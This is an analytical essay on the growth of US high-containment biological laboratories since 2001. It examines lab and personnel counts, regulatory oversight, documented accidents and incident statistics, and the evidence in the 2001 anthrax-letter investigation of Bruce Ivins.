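Two other attempts at a national count did no better. A NIAID survey identified 277 BSL-3 laboratories but had a low response rate. The homeland security and health departments, required by the Project BioShield Act of 2004 to produce an estimate, arrived at 630 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories combined, relying heavily on the number of registered facilities. Critics outside government objected to that estimate too, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's registered total of 1,643 is about six times the NIAID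 figure, though both count roughly the same thing. Most of the difference probably comes from counting buildings in one case and rooms in the other.

None of the 12 federal agencies that GAO surveyed was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories, and none knew how many there were. Some intelligence agencies told GAO that after another attack like the anthrax letters, they would need to know where the unregistered laboratories were to identify every possible source of the material.

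### The claim of a twentyfold rise in access

Some critics of the expansion have said that the number of people or institutions with access to potential bioweapons agents rose about twentyfold after 2001. The registration data can't confirm this, and they make it look unlikely under the legal definition of access.

The number of people with access to select agents in 2001 was almost certainly in the thousands, which is too high for the claim of a twentyfold rise to be right if it is about people. The highest available count is the 15,300 approvals that the Congressional Research Service obtained from the two regulators in February 2009, and a twentyfold rise to that figure would mean that only about 765 people had access in 2001. But the Congressional Research Service also reports that about 200 institutions transferred or destroyed their select agents rather than register under the new rules.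 If each of those institutions had just four people with access, they alone would exceed 765, before counting anyone at the hundreds of institutions that did register.

The post-2001 laws led some institutions that held dangerous pathogens to leave the field, while new funding brought others in. A count that begins in 2004 misses those departures, so the number of institutions probably grew less between 2001 and 2009 than the growth in laboratories suggests.

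The critics' claim is better supported if it is about research activity, because NIAID's biodefense grants rose steeply after 2001. Many scientists who had legal access to anthrax or plague before 2001 may have done very little work with these pathogens, and biodefense money gave them reason to do more. That would raise the risk of accidents without changing the number of people approved for access.

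### The call for one body to weigh the risk

GAO's main recommendation in 2009 was that the National Security Advisor name a single entity to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. This entity would keep the number of laboratories no greater than necessary, balance their risks against their benefits and decide what oversight they needed. The select agent rules required each institution to assess only the risks of its own laboratories.

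In 2007 GAO said that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. By 2009 it said only that the relative risk of new and established laboratories was unknown, and that nobody was responsible for determining whether the combined risk rose in proportion to the number of laboratories or at some other rate. Critics can reasonably cite GAO for the claim that expansion raised the risk, because experts told it that each laboratory carries some baseline risk, but GAO did not find that new laboratories were riskier than old ones.

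CDC's select agent office, the regulator, grew only from 25 inspectors in FY2004 to 28 in FY2008, while the number of registered BSL-3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to about 49. Its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million over the same years. Those sums also paid for an import permit program, but they are more than twice the $5 million a year that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had guessed, so the center underestimated federal spending on oversight. It is harder to defend the budget falling while the number of laboratories was growing fastest. GAO found no evaluation of how the decline affected the quality of oversight.

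Compliance was poor where auditors looked. The health department's inspector general found that 11 of the 15 universities and all eight of the state, local, private and commercial laboratories it audited did not fully comply with the select agent rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. By April 2009, CDC had referred 48 institutions for possible penalties, and 13 had received fines totaling just under $2 million. Failing to comply fully can mean a gap in the paperwork, so these figures are weak evidence of danger, but they do show that practice fell short of the written rules.

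In 2013 GAO reported that the government still lacked an assessment of the nation's need for high-containment laboratories. In 2016 it reviewed the departments that run them and found that many had incomplete or outdated safety policies. In 2017 it examined the select agent program and found that it was not structurally independent of the laboratories it oversaw, because CDC and the Agriculture Department, which run the program, also run laboratories that hold select agents. The two agencies had tried to limit the conflict by inspecting each other's facilities. GAO asked them to assess the risks of the arrangement but did not call for a separate regulator.

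An independent biosafety agency would go further, because it would neither run laboratories nor fund research in them. The usual comparison is Britain, where the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator, must give consent or a license before a new high-containment laboratory starts work with certain pathogens. When GAO wrote, Britain was about to require laboratories to consult the regulator before construction as well. American reformers have also looked to aviation. In its 2007 testimony, GAO mentioned aviation's incident-reporting system as a possible model, because investigators can study mistakes without attributing them to individuals.

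Congress has long had options for counting and regulating laboratories. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service suggested a national survey and needs assessment, perhaps with a halt to new construction until both were complete. It also described licenses for buildings and staff, and a broader select agent program. It warned that the strictest version could slow research on countermeasures and put American companies at a disadvantage. In 2024 Senator Rand Paul proposed an independent board to review federal funding of high-risk biological research, but the board would decide on grants, not count laboratories. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) still listed keeping the current system as an option while Congress waited to see how agencies carried out a new policy on life sciences research.

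GAO asked for someone to work out how many laboratories the country needs, which would not have required a new regulator. The case for leaving regulation as it is is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to that request. The select agent program already covers the most dangerous pathogens, and a new agency could take years to build the expertise that CDC and the Agriculture Department have.

### The sector in 2024 and since

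The number of institutions registered with the Federal Select Agent Program eventually fell. The Congressional Research Service counted 386 in early 2009. There were 291 in 2015 and 230 at the end of 2024, about 40 percent fewer than in 2009, despite small increases in 2022 and 2024.

The number of people with access has fallen by a similar proportion, from about 15,300 to 8,902. GAO's figure of 10,365 covers only CDC's approvals, so measuring from it would understate the decline, at 14 percent. Part of the drop may be administrative. Approvals lasted five years in 2009 and now last three, so people who no longer need access should leave the count sooner. The 2024 report also counts each person once, while the earlier total may have counted some people twice.

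It is less clear why institutions left. The program recorded 105 withdrawals from 2015 to 2024, and the three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Academic researchers had complained since the early 2000s that the rules were too onerous, so regulation may have partly served the purpose of a national plan. Whatever the reason, the critics' second premise is much more accurate for the 2000s than for the years since 2015.

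The most dangerous work has not shrunk in the same way. Eight institutions, five of them federal, had approval for BSL-4 work in 2024, while six had operating BSL-4 laboratories in 2009. And 119 of the 230 were registered for Tier 1 agents, which the government considers most likely to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage if misused. They include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The count of current approvals also leaves out people whose approval has ended. Someone who left a laboratory in 2012 no longer has access to its agents but still has the training, and the number of such people can only have grown.

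Later counts may fall further for reasons other than closures. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, from the select agent list as of January 16, 2025. They were the three agents most often registered with CDC in 2024. An institution whose only select agents were these species could then leave the register and continue the same work.

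The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025. A lapse in government funding limited its operations from October 1 to November 12 that year, and it sent 88 percent of the reports on time, down from 100 percent in each of the previous three years. The disruption was modest, but it is another case in which oversight depended on a budget that did not rise and fall with the laboratories' own funding.

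Some laboratories from the expansion have also stopped work. In April 2025, NIH halted research at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, one of the BSL-4 projects on GAO's 2009 list. The health department attributed the halt to personnel problems that had compromised the facility's safety culture. *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*, an article in The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of this kind of research, reports that in August 2025 NIH transferred Heinz Feldmann, a senior virologist at its Montana laboratory, to run the facility. If so, NIH was probably not planning then to close it permanently.

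NIAID would probably give biodefense and pandemic preparedness lower priority in a reorganization, according to a *Nature* report relayed by Van Beusekom (2026) in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget then funded work on dangerous and emerging pathogens and on radiation and chemical threats. The government has also shut down some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

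The registration figures would not necessarily show a pause in experiments, because a laboratory can stay on the register as long as it still holds select agents. If the funding that built these laboratories ends, the risk from experiments should fall quickly, but the stored pathogens will need staff, maintenance and security until someone destroys or moves them.

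## Accidents in the expanded laboratories

The growth in laboratories and staff matters to the critics mainly because it may have led to more accidents, their third premise. People who accept this premise usually cite a few well-publicized incidents, while defenders of the expansion cite national statistics in which serious harm is rare. The incidents are more useful for understanding how accidents happen. The statistics are a better guide to how often they happen, but include only accidents that someone noticed and reported.

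### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning equipment following an experiment with *Brucella* bacteria, which were then select agents. The disease causes flu-like symptoms and in severe cases infects the nervous system. She had a doctorate in microbiology and had directed a BSL-2 laboratory for five years, but she normally worked with tuberculosis and had come only to help run the equipment. GAO found that she had no authorization to work with *Brucella* and that the university had not trained her in its hazards.

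Federal inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing, because nobody, including her, knew about the exposure. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment. Her doctor did not know what she worked with and thought she had flu, so she went back to her normal activities. When the symptoms got worse, a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood, and she remembered the experiment. By the time a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis in mid-April, she was seriously ill.

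The rules required Texas A&M to report the *Brucella* illness to CDC immediately. It did so only a year later, after a watchdog group found the case in documents obtained under the state's freedom of information law. Inspectors then discovered that several workers had raised antibody levels against the bacterium that causes Q fever, which the university had not reported either. Texas A&M replied that one of them had recently worked in a Chinese laboratory where the bacterium was present, and another said the exposure dated back many years. CDC officials thought the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. Some accounts of the case refer to "infections", but only the *Brucella* illness was a confirmed infection.

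CDC suspended the university's *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all its select agent work in June. Workers without a security check had reportedly also had access to select agents, according to the Congressional Research Service. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, more than half of all fines imposed on institutions under the program by spring 2009.

Texas A&M also told regulators that it would treat a raised antibody level as an exposure only if the person developed symptoms. About half of the people who catch Q fever never develop symptoms, so the rule would have hidden many infections. CDC officials said the rule would violate the regulations. In January 2008 the two regulators published guidance on how to assess possible exposures, which probably increased the number of incidents institutions reported.

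### Samples that turned out to be alive

In June 2014, CDC staff in Atlanta handled anthrax samples that they believed were dead but that may have been alive. The samples came from a BSL-3 laboratory that CDC had set up in 1999 to respond to bioterrorism. They were part of work on identifying dangerous bacteria quickly, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* (2014). The staff who received them worked at a lower biosafety level, without the protective gear that live anthrax requires.

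The CDC first said that about 75 people might be at risk, and members of the Senate health committee (HELP) cited that number in a letter demanding an explanation. Later news reports put the number as high as 84, according to EHS Today's *CDC Staffers Possibly Exposed to Anthrax Because of Safety Lapses*. Scott Becker, director of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, told the Associated Press (2014) that this appeared to be the largest potential anthrax exposure in a laboratory since 2001.

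Despite those numbers, nobody fell ill, and CDC's review concluded that exposure was extremely unlikely but not impossible, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident* (2014). CDC had offered the staff antibiotics, but by the end of the month it was advising some of them to stop because preliminary tests made exposure to live bacteria "highly unlikely", Steenhuysen (2014) reported for Reuters.

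The laboratory had not used validated procedures, and CDC promised retraining and possible disciplinary action, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. Becker thought CDC's first statement pointed to human error and "not a system failure". That explanation became harder to defend in July, when CDC disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had sent the Agriculture Department a sample of a milder bird flu virus contaminated with highly pathogenic H5N1.

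CDC again knew of no infections. AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reports that CDC temporarily closed the influenza laboratory, halted work in the anthrax laboratory and stopped all transfers of biological material from its most secure laboratories. CDC also introduced standard tests for cross-contamination before samples leave a laboratory, and reviewed how it separated work on select agents from other work in shared rooms. CDC would not have needed such broad changes if it had blamed one careless scientist.

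The Army made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, had for about a decade been shipping live anthrax in samples that were meant to be dead. The samples went to dozens of laboratories in the United States and some abroad, many of which used them to develop or check detection tests. The department's count of recipients kept rising for months. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, though some staff took antibiotics as a precaution. The department stopped the shipments. Its reviewers found no single cause but criticized the lack of validated standards for killing the spores and confirming they were dead. The Army had continued shipping for most of a year after CDC's well-publicized failure of the same kind.

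CDC's bioterrorism laboratory opened before the anthrax letters, and Dugway is decades older, so neither accident happened because an inexperienced university had built a new laboratory. But both anthrax incidents came from work on detection, which seems like one of the safest kinds of biodefense, and demand for detection tests rose as the biodefense budget grew.

### When the building fails

GAO also examined accidents that had little to do with handling pathogens. In June 2007, lightning knocked out the main power to CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. The backup generators could not supply it because construction workers had earlier cut a buried grounding cable and no one had noticed. The building, which was not yet in use and held no live agents, lost the negative air pressure that keeps organisms inside. In July 2008, a bird hit a transformer and a generator failed, leaving buildings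 with BSL-3 laboratories on battery power alone for about an hour.

These failures caused no release because other layers of containment still worked. GAO did not consider that sufficient and wanted institutions to test each layer separately. It also noted that no building codes existed specifically for high-containment laboratories. The 2007 failure is more clearly a result of the expansion than the anthrax incidents are, because it happened in a new laboratory.

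The most serious case in GAO's review was an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious livestock disease, on farms near the Pirbright laboratories in southern England in August 2007. Investigators found cracked and leaking drains at the site. They suspected that contaminated waste water had escaped into the soil and that vehicles had carried the virus away in mud, but they could not establish the cause definitively. A 2001 epidemic of the same disease, which did not start in a laboratory, had cost British taxpayers more than £3 billion. The 2007 release happened under the British licensing system that American reformers often cite as a model.

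### The national reports

Institutions must notify the Federal Select Agent Program of any theft, loss or release of a select agent. Releases include needlesticks, animal bites and spills outside a safety cabinet, so most never leave the room. Henkel, Miller and Weyant, three CDC officials, reviewed the 727 reports CDC received from 2004 to 2010. They found no thefts and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, a fungus sample that a commercial carrier had apparently destroyed.

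CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) also reports 11 infections among laboratory workers. Six were *Brucella* infections, four were tularemia, and one came from a soil fungus. Nobody died, and none of the workers infected anyone else. With about 10,000 approved people a year for seven years, the rate was 1.6 infections per 10,000 people a year. Because there were so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.8 and 2.8.

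The officials compared this with the rate of occupational illness in all scientific research and development, which ranged from 22.3 per 10,000 workers in 2006 to 15.9 in 2009. The comparison makes the select agent laboratories look safer than it should, because occupational illness includes conditions such as skin disorders and hearing loss, while the figure of 1.6 covers only infections with listed agents. That figure is also an average over everyone with approval, including support staff who do not handle pathogens.

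The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick published a more precise measure, also described by CIDRAP. In 2010 its staff entered BSL-3 laboratories 40,631 times and had 34 safety incidents, 15 of which involved a possible exposure. They entered BSL-4 laboratories 11,011 times and had six incidents, three of which involved a possible exposure. The rate was about one possible exposure for every 2,700 BSL-3 entries and one for every 3,700 BSL-4 entries. The institute reported no illnesses. If other institutions published their entry counts, researchers could compare new laboratories with old ones.

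The Federal Select Agent Program released its first annual report in June 2016. It listed 199 incidents in 2015 in which workers may have come into contact with a select agent or toxin, and nobody became sick, according to SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*. For 2024, the latest year available, the program counted 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, such as a laboratory using up material without updating its inventory, and the institution later recovered the ninth. None of the releases caused illness.

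Only 83 of the 273 releases came from registered institutions. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, mostly hospital and diagnostic laboratories that handle a select agent in a patient's sample before identifying it. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release in 2024, 876 worked at unregistered institutions. More than nine-tenths of the people in the latest accident figures were therefore probably doing work that would exist without any biodefense program. Critics who cite the total as a measure of accidents caused by the expansion are mostly counting accidents that probably had other causes.

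### Laboratories, institutions or people

The expected increase in accidents from the expansion depends on the unit of exposure, which is whatever creates an opportunity for an accident, such as a laboratory, a worker or a shipment. If there had been ten accidents in 2004 and the rate per unit had stayed constant, the number expected in 2008, based on CDC's registrations, would vary greatly with the unit used.

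| Unit of exposure | 2004 | 2008 | Ten accidents in 2004 become | Accidents it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | 33 | Failures of power, airflow or drains |
| Institutions running them | 150 | 242 | 16 | Failures of training, supervision or reporting |
| People with access approval | 8,335 | 10,365 | 12 | Spills, needlesticks and animal bites |

Bench accidents such as needlesticks happen only when people are working, so they should rise with the number of workers or, better still, the hours they work. Freezers of stored pathogens need power and maintenance even when nobody is there, so building failures should rise with the number of laboratories. The failures at Texas A&M were mostly in management, so the number of institutions is a suitable count for them. The case also shows a weakness in counting approved people, because the worker who fell ill was not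 authorized to work with the organism that infected her.

Shipping accidents need to be measured separately. CDC recorded about 490 transfers a year from 2004 to 2010, while institutions completed 188 in 2024 under both regulators, so exposure to shipping accidents has probably fallen. But the rules exempt killed material, so no count of transfers would have included the Dugway samples, which were shipped as killed. Dugway was sending them during the years for which CDC officials found only one lost shipment, a finding that is correct for the shipments the government knew contained live agents.

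Most of the recorded infections probably happened during bench work, so the 24 percent increase is the best basis for estimating harm to workers. At 1.6 infections per 10,000 people, it would mean about one extra infection every three years. Even if infections had risen in proportion to the number of laboratories, there would have been only one or two more a year by 2008. Harm on that scale matters to the people involved, but the expansion was controversial because of a different danger.

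### More accidents or better reporting

Institutions sent CDC 16 reports of theft, loss or release in 2004 and 269 in 2010, almost seventeen times as many. Registered laboratories had roughly tripled by 2008 and approved staff had grown by a quarter. If the reports tracked accidents, the accident rate would have risen about fivefold per laboratory and more than tenfold per person. Such a decline in safety is hard to explain while regulation was getting stricter.

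CDC officials attributed the rise mainly to outreach and to the guidance of early 2008. They had an interest in that explanation because they were assessing their own program, but other evidence supports it. By 2010 unregistered institutions were filing more reports than registered ones, 148 against 96, as one would expect if hospital laboratories were learning that the rules applied to them. Incident rates also depend heavily on what counts as an incident. The Army's rate of BSL-4 incidents rose from 0.054 percent of entries in 2010 to 0.261 percent in 2011 because the institute had begun recording tiny holes in the outer layer of gloves. Possible exposures in the same laboratories fell from three to one.

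Many accidents probably still go unreported. Experts told GAO that this was highly likely because most incidents have no serious consequences. GAO also found that the research literature describes other barriers to reporting, including embarrassment, fear of punishment and the risk of losing grants. Texas A&M was an extreme case because the university did not report even a severe illness. Seven months after the anthrax letters, an Army inspection at Fort Detrick found that anthrax bacteria had escaped from secure rooms into unprotected parts of a building and that staff had not adequately reported exposures. The low number of reports from before and just after the expansion began is therefore poor evidence of how safe laboratories were then.

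A laboratory that reports nothing is not necessarily safe, either. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a review by the health department's inspector general, was prompted by a concern that institutions with no reports for several years might be underreporting and might pose a greater risk than those that report regularly. Joseph Kanabrocki, then a biosafety official at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP that the government should separate exposures at work from thefts and losses, partly to encourage reporting. The reports also leave out accidents with unlisted pathogens because, as Kuiken notes, no overarching federal law covers laboratory biosafety beyond the listed agents.

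Reports from registered institutions are the fairest basis for judging the rate per person, because those institutions had the most practice with the rules. They submitted 96 reports in 2010, when about 10,000 people had approval, and 83 reports of releases in 2024, when 8,902 did. Both rates are just under one report per hundred people. The comparison is rough, because the 2010 figure covers only CDC and includes losses, but it gives no evidence that the work became more dangerous per person.

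The infection rate may have fallen since 2010, but the evidence is thin. At the earlier rate, one would expect about 1.4 infections among the people approved in 2024, with roughly a one in four chance of none. In addition, the later reports count illnesses, whereas CDC's officials counted infections, and the Q fever dispute shows how much the two counts can differ.

The third premise is therefore probably right about the direction of change up to 2009. At a constant accident rate, bench accidents would have risen by at least a quarter, and perhaps by much more, because new grants gave people who already had access more work. Better training and supervision may have offset some of this increase, but nobody measured the effect. The same reasoning implies that the risk has fallen since then, because the number of people with access has dropped by roughly 40 percent.

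### Infections without an outbreak

Defenders of the expansion rely heavily on the Federal Select Agent Program's record of no illness among the general public and no outbreaks among animals or plants. That record does rule out some fears, since the 22 years without an outbreak from 2003 to 2024 would be very unlikely if laboratories had been causing one every three or four years.

Arithmetic supports the critics' reply that a rare, very large accident would not show up in such a record. If the annual chance of a laboratory outbreak were 1 percent, the chance of 22 years without one would be about 80 percent (0.99 to the 22nd power). If the expansion had doubled the annual chance to 2 percent, the chance of a clean record would still be 64 percent. A clean record is likely either way, so it can hardly show whether the expansion doubled the risk. Even an annual chance of 13 percent would produce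 a clean record about one time in 20.

Even a small annual chance of an outbreak can outweigh all the ordinary accidents. If an outbreak had a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, compared with no recorded deaths among laboratory workers. Both the probability and the death toll in this example are invented, and critics who use this kind of calculation need evidence for their own figures. The record of small accidents is some evidence, because a large accident would probably begin as a small one.

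The 11 infected workers did not infect anyone else, but *Brucella*, tularemia and the soil fungus rarely or never spread between people. Their cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a laboratory would contain a contagious disease. The Texas A&M worker lived normally for weeks with an undiagnosed infection. GAO observed that it was fortunate she had caught something that does not spread easily, since other organisms in high-containment laboratories, such as the SARS coronavirus, spread through coughing.

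Much of the new money went to anthrax, which limits what critics can claim about the expansion as a whole. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an accident with it could kill workers or neighbors without starting an epidemic. The risk of a very large accident comes mostly from the smaller number of laboratories that handle contagious viruses, and counting every BSL-3 laboratory greatly overstates how many places could cause one. So the influenza shipment of 2014 was probably a more worrying mistake than the anthrax exposure, although far fewer people remember it.

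## The insider and the 2001 letters

The critics' third premise covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Accidents happen often enough to count, but the American evidence on insiders is mainly one case, the anthrax letters. The government blames them on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took his own life in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and named him as the only attacker.

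### The case against Bruce Ivins

The government's case begins with a flask of anthrax spores, labeled RMR-1029, that Ivins prepared in 1997 for vaccine tests on animals. The letters contained the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and then went to the Army institute. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked different, and the scientists traced the differences to particular mutations. FBI contractors developed tests for four of these mutations and screened 1,070 samples of the strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Only eight samples had all four, and the Department of Justice concluded from laboratory records that all eight came from Ivins's flask.

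Other people could have reached the material too. In September and October 2001, 14 people had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask. Investigators also checked everyone who might have had access since 1997: 131 people with access to those rooms, 246 in a second building at Fort Detrick, and 42 at a commercial laboratory in the Midwest to which Ivins had sent some of the spores. These add up to 419, the number of eliminated suspects given in ProPublica's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax*. The true number of people is probably lower, because some had access to both Army buildings.

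The investigators had stronger reasons for eliminating some people than others. At the commercial laboratory, 37 of the 42 worked full shifts on both September 17 and 18, so they could not have made the 16-hour round trip to Princeton, New Jersey, where the first letters were mailed. At Fort Detrick, the investigators relied more on entry records, interviews and judgments about who had the skill.

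Those entry records are the second-strongest evidence against Ivins, after the flask. They show how long he spent in the rooms on evenings and weekends in 2001.

| Period in 2001 | Ivins's evening and weekend time in the rooms |
|---|---|
| January to July | 1 hour 15 minutes a month on average |
| August | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| September | 31 hours 28 minutes |
| October | 16 hours 13 minutes |
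| November | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| December | 3 hours 4 minutes |

Ivins was alone there for more than two hours on each of the three nights before the first mailing window opened, and he went in on eight consecutive nights before the second. He told investigators he wanted to escape a difficult home life. On five of those eight nights he made notes on the health of mice in a colleague's study, which would justify a short visit. The Department of Justice found no work that explained the rest. It also stressed that he had no alibi for either mailing, but few people could account for every hour of a three-day window years later.

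His behavior afterwards looked suspicious. He tested his work area for anthrax without permission, cleaned up what he found and did not report it. In 2002 he gave the FBI questionable samples from his flask. He emailed himself 12 reasons why two former colleagues, also his best friends, had probably committed the crime. He had been obsessed with a sorority for decades, and the letters were mailed from a box outside its Princeton chapter's office, about three hours' drive from his home. During the same period he was advising the investigators, because few others knew enough about anthrax to help them.

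Some of this conduct is as consistent with fear as with guilt. The FBI had also suspected the wrong scientist before. In August 2002 the public learned that investigators were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. They eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

### The alleged motive

Prosecutors argued that Ivins sent the letters partly to rescue his life's work, more than 20 years of research on anthrax vaccines. By the summer of 2001 the vaccine program was in trouble. The existing vaccine's manufacturer could not meet the potency standard, and in early September Ivins wrote that the institute was down to its last approved lot. He and his colleagues could not work with anthrax unless their vaccinations were up to date. Managers were considering moving him to research on glanders, another bacterial disease, and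 one of them recalled him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher!" He also resented critics who blamed the vaccine for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War.

Within a few months of the letters, the Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine even though it did not meet the original potency standard. Ivins later received an award for his anthrax work, though the Department of Justice conceded that he could hardly have expected it.

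If the prosecutors were right, a biodefense scientist attacked the public to show that the country needed biodefense. This is the most damaging version of the critics' argument, because the program's own incentives would have produced the threat. But the motive is an inference. The emails prosecutors published show that Ivins was worried and angry about his work, but none mentions a plan to save it. His colleagues on the vaccine program faced the same professional threat and did not attack anyone. To explain the difference, prosecutors pointed to his mental health. In 2000 he had written to a former colleague about paranoid and delusional thoughts that frightened him, but most people with such symptoms never hurt anyone.

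The alleged motive also fits awkwardly with the argument against expansion, because Ivins supposedly acted out of fear of losing his program and had not profited from a boom. A larger biodefense sector gives more people careers that depend on the threat, and a later contraction endangers more of those careers. One uncertain case can't show whether expansion or contraction matters more, but it gives critics of the expansion some reason to care how the government shrinks the sector.

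### What the reviews found

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. But the committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it.

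The committee's main concern was that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock of the strain, a possibility that the FBI had not rigorously explored. The FBI's collection offers some evidence against this, because none of the other 1,062 samples had all four mutations. But the FBI's instructions to laboratories were too loose to guarantee consistent samples, and the tests could miss mutations. A university sample that may have come from Ivins's flask tested negative, and one explanation the Department of Justice offered was that Ivins had diluted it too much for the tests to work. If so, a negative result did not reliably show that a sample was unconnected to the letters.

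The National Research Council also found that the flask was not the immediate source of the spores in the letters. If they did descend from it, someone must have grown new ones. The committee could not say what skills that took, and it thought the work might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. This uncertainty weakens the government's claim that very few people could have done the work, and it makes the match between Ivins's late nights and the mailings less significant as evidence.

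It also weakens a common argument in Ivins's defense. emptywheel's blog post *GAO Analysis Highlights Lab Samples Excluded in Sloppy FBI Anthrax Investigation* calls the FBI's conclusion highly suspect and says it is very unlikely that Ivins could have made all the material alone. Some of his former colleagues have raised similar doubts. If scientists cannot tell how much time or skill the work required, they can't confidently say it was beyond one experienced researcher.

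According to the Associated Press (2011), the National Research Council committee found the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) reached a similar judgment about the genetic tests. It found them generally valid and in line with the FBI's criteria, but one of the four contractors had skipped a key step in checking that its test worked as intended. The FBI had not understood how the mutations arose, rigorously controlled how laboratories sampled their stocks, or measured the uncertainty in its results. GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

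A behavioral panel was much more willing to judge Ivins. In 2009 Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorized experts in psychiatry and other fields to study Ivins's mental health records and the investigative files. They found the FBI's case persuasive and wrote that he "had the motivation and the means", according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011) objects that the panel's chair, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted on the investigation. The objection is fair, and nobody argued the other side before the panel, so its agreement with the FBI is weaker evidence than its access to the records might suggest.

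Ivins remains the most likely sender among the people the FBI examined, based on the evidence made public. The case against him depends mostly on the flask and the late nights together, since neither would mean much alone. A defense lawyer could have attacked both, and it is hard to say what a jury would have decided.

### If someone else sent the letters

Much of the critics' point would hold even if Ivins was innocent. The Department of Justice found that 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad held the Ames strain, and that all of them had obtained it directly or indirectly from Fort Detrick. Nobody has recorded the strain in nature since 1981. So the bacteria in the letters almost certainly came from a research collection. The sender could have been an employee, a thief or someone an employee supplied.

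Near the end of its study, the National Research Council learned that investigators had tested samples from an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Some samples gave inconsistent signs of DNA from the Ames strain, but nobody could grow live bacteria from them. The committee wanted a fuller review that included classified documents. If the signs were real, they would support a different suspect, but the strain would still have had to leave a laboratory first.

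Security at the Army institute was poor enough to make a theft plausible. In 2002 two outside teams, one from Sandia National Laboratories and one from the Army's inspector general, examined Fort Detrick. Their reports became public about nine years later, when ProPublica, McClatchy and the PBS program Frontline obtained them. The institute let new staff work with dangerous organisms before their background checks were complete. Its personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. The Sandia team concluded that the laboratory had little ability to detect a small diversion of material. It also cited an earlier study that found 11 cases of terrorists or other non-state groups obtaining biological agents from legitimate collections.

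These findings weaken the case against Ivins because they suggest that more people could have taken the spores than the FBI assumed. For the same reason, they strengthen the general case that insiders are dangerous. If Ivins was innocent, the story about his motive and any lessons about screening for someone like him would be unfounded.

### The letters came before the expansion

Elisa Harris, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, used the accusation against Ivins to argue for a smaller program. Two weeks after his death, she wrote in *The Killers in the Lab* (Harris, 2008) that American biodefense "risks creating the very threat it is meant to fight". She noted that more than 7,200 researchers had approval to work with anthrax, so many that experienced people in the field no longer knew everyone else. She wanted the government to concentrate the work in fewer laboratories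 and keep live agents out of most of the research until the final stages.

But the letters predate the expansion, so they can't show that the expansion caused an attack. If anything, they make it harder to argue that a small program is safe.

Harris's point about scientists knowing one another is stronger. In December 2001 Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax expert, told the Wall Street Journal, "We know this guy. One of us knows him." In a field that small, people can notice when a colleague starts to behave strangely, and growth makes this harder. But if Ivins was the sender, his colleagues' familiarity with him did not prevent the attacks even when the field was small. C. J. Peters, a virologist who had worked with him, remembered him as "kind of a weird guy" whom most colleagues saw as simply nerdy, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*.

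### What one attack implies about the risk

A single attack gives a very rough estimate of the risk from insiders. If about 10,000 people had access to select agents throughout the 25 years from 2001 to 2026, and one of them carried out an attack, that would be one attack in 250,000 person-years. The chance of an attack would be about four in a million per person per year.

The true rate could be very different, because one event might be good or bad luck. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, can measure this uncertainty. If the expected number of attacks in the period is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing exactly one is λ × e^(−λ). After one observed attack, the 95 percent interval for λ runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. At the low end, the chance of seeing any attack was only 2.5 percent, and at the high end, the chance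 of seeing one or none was also 2.5 percent.

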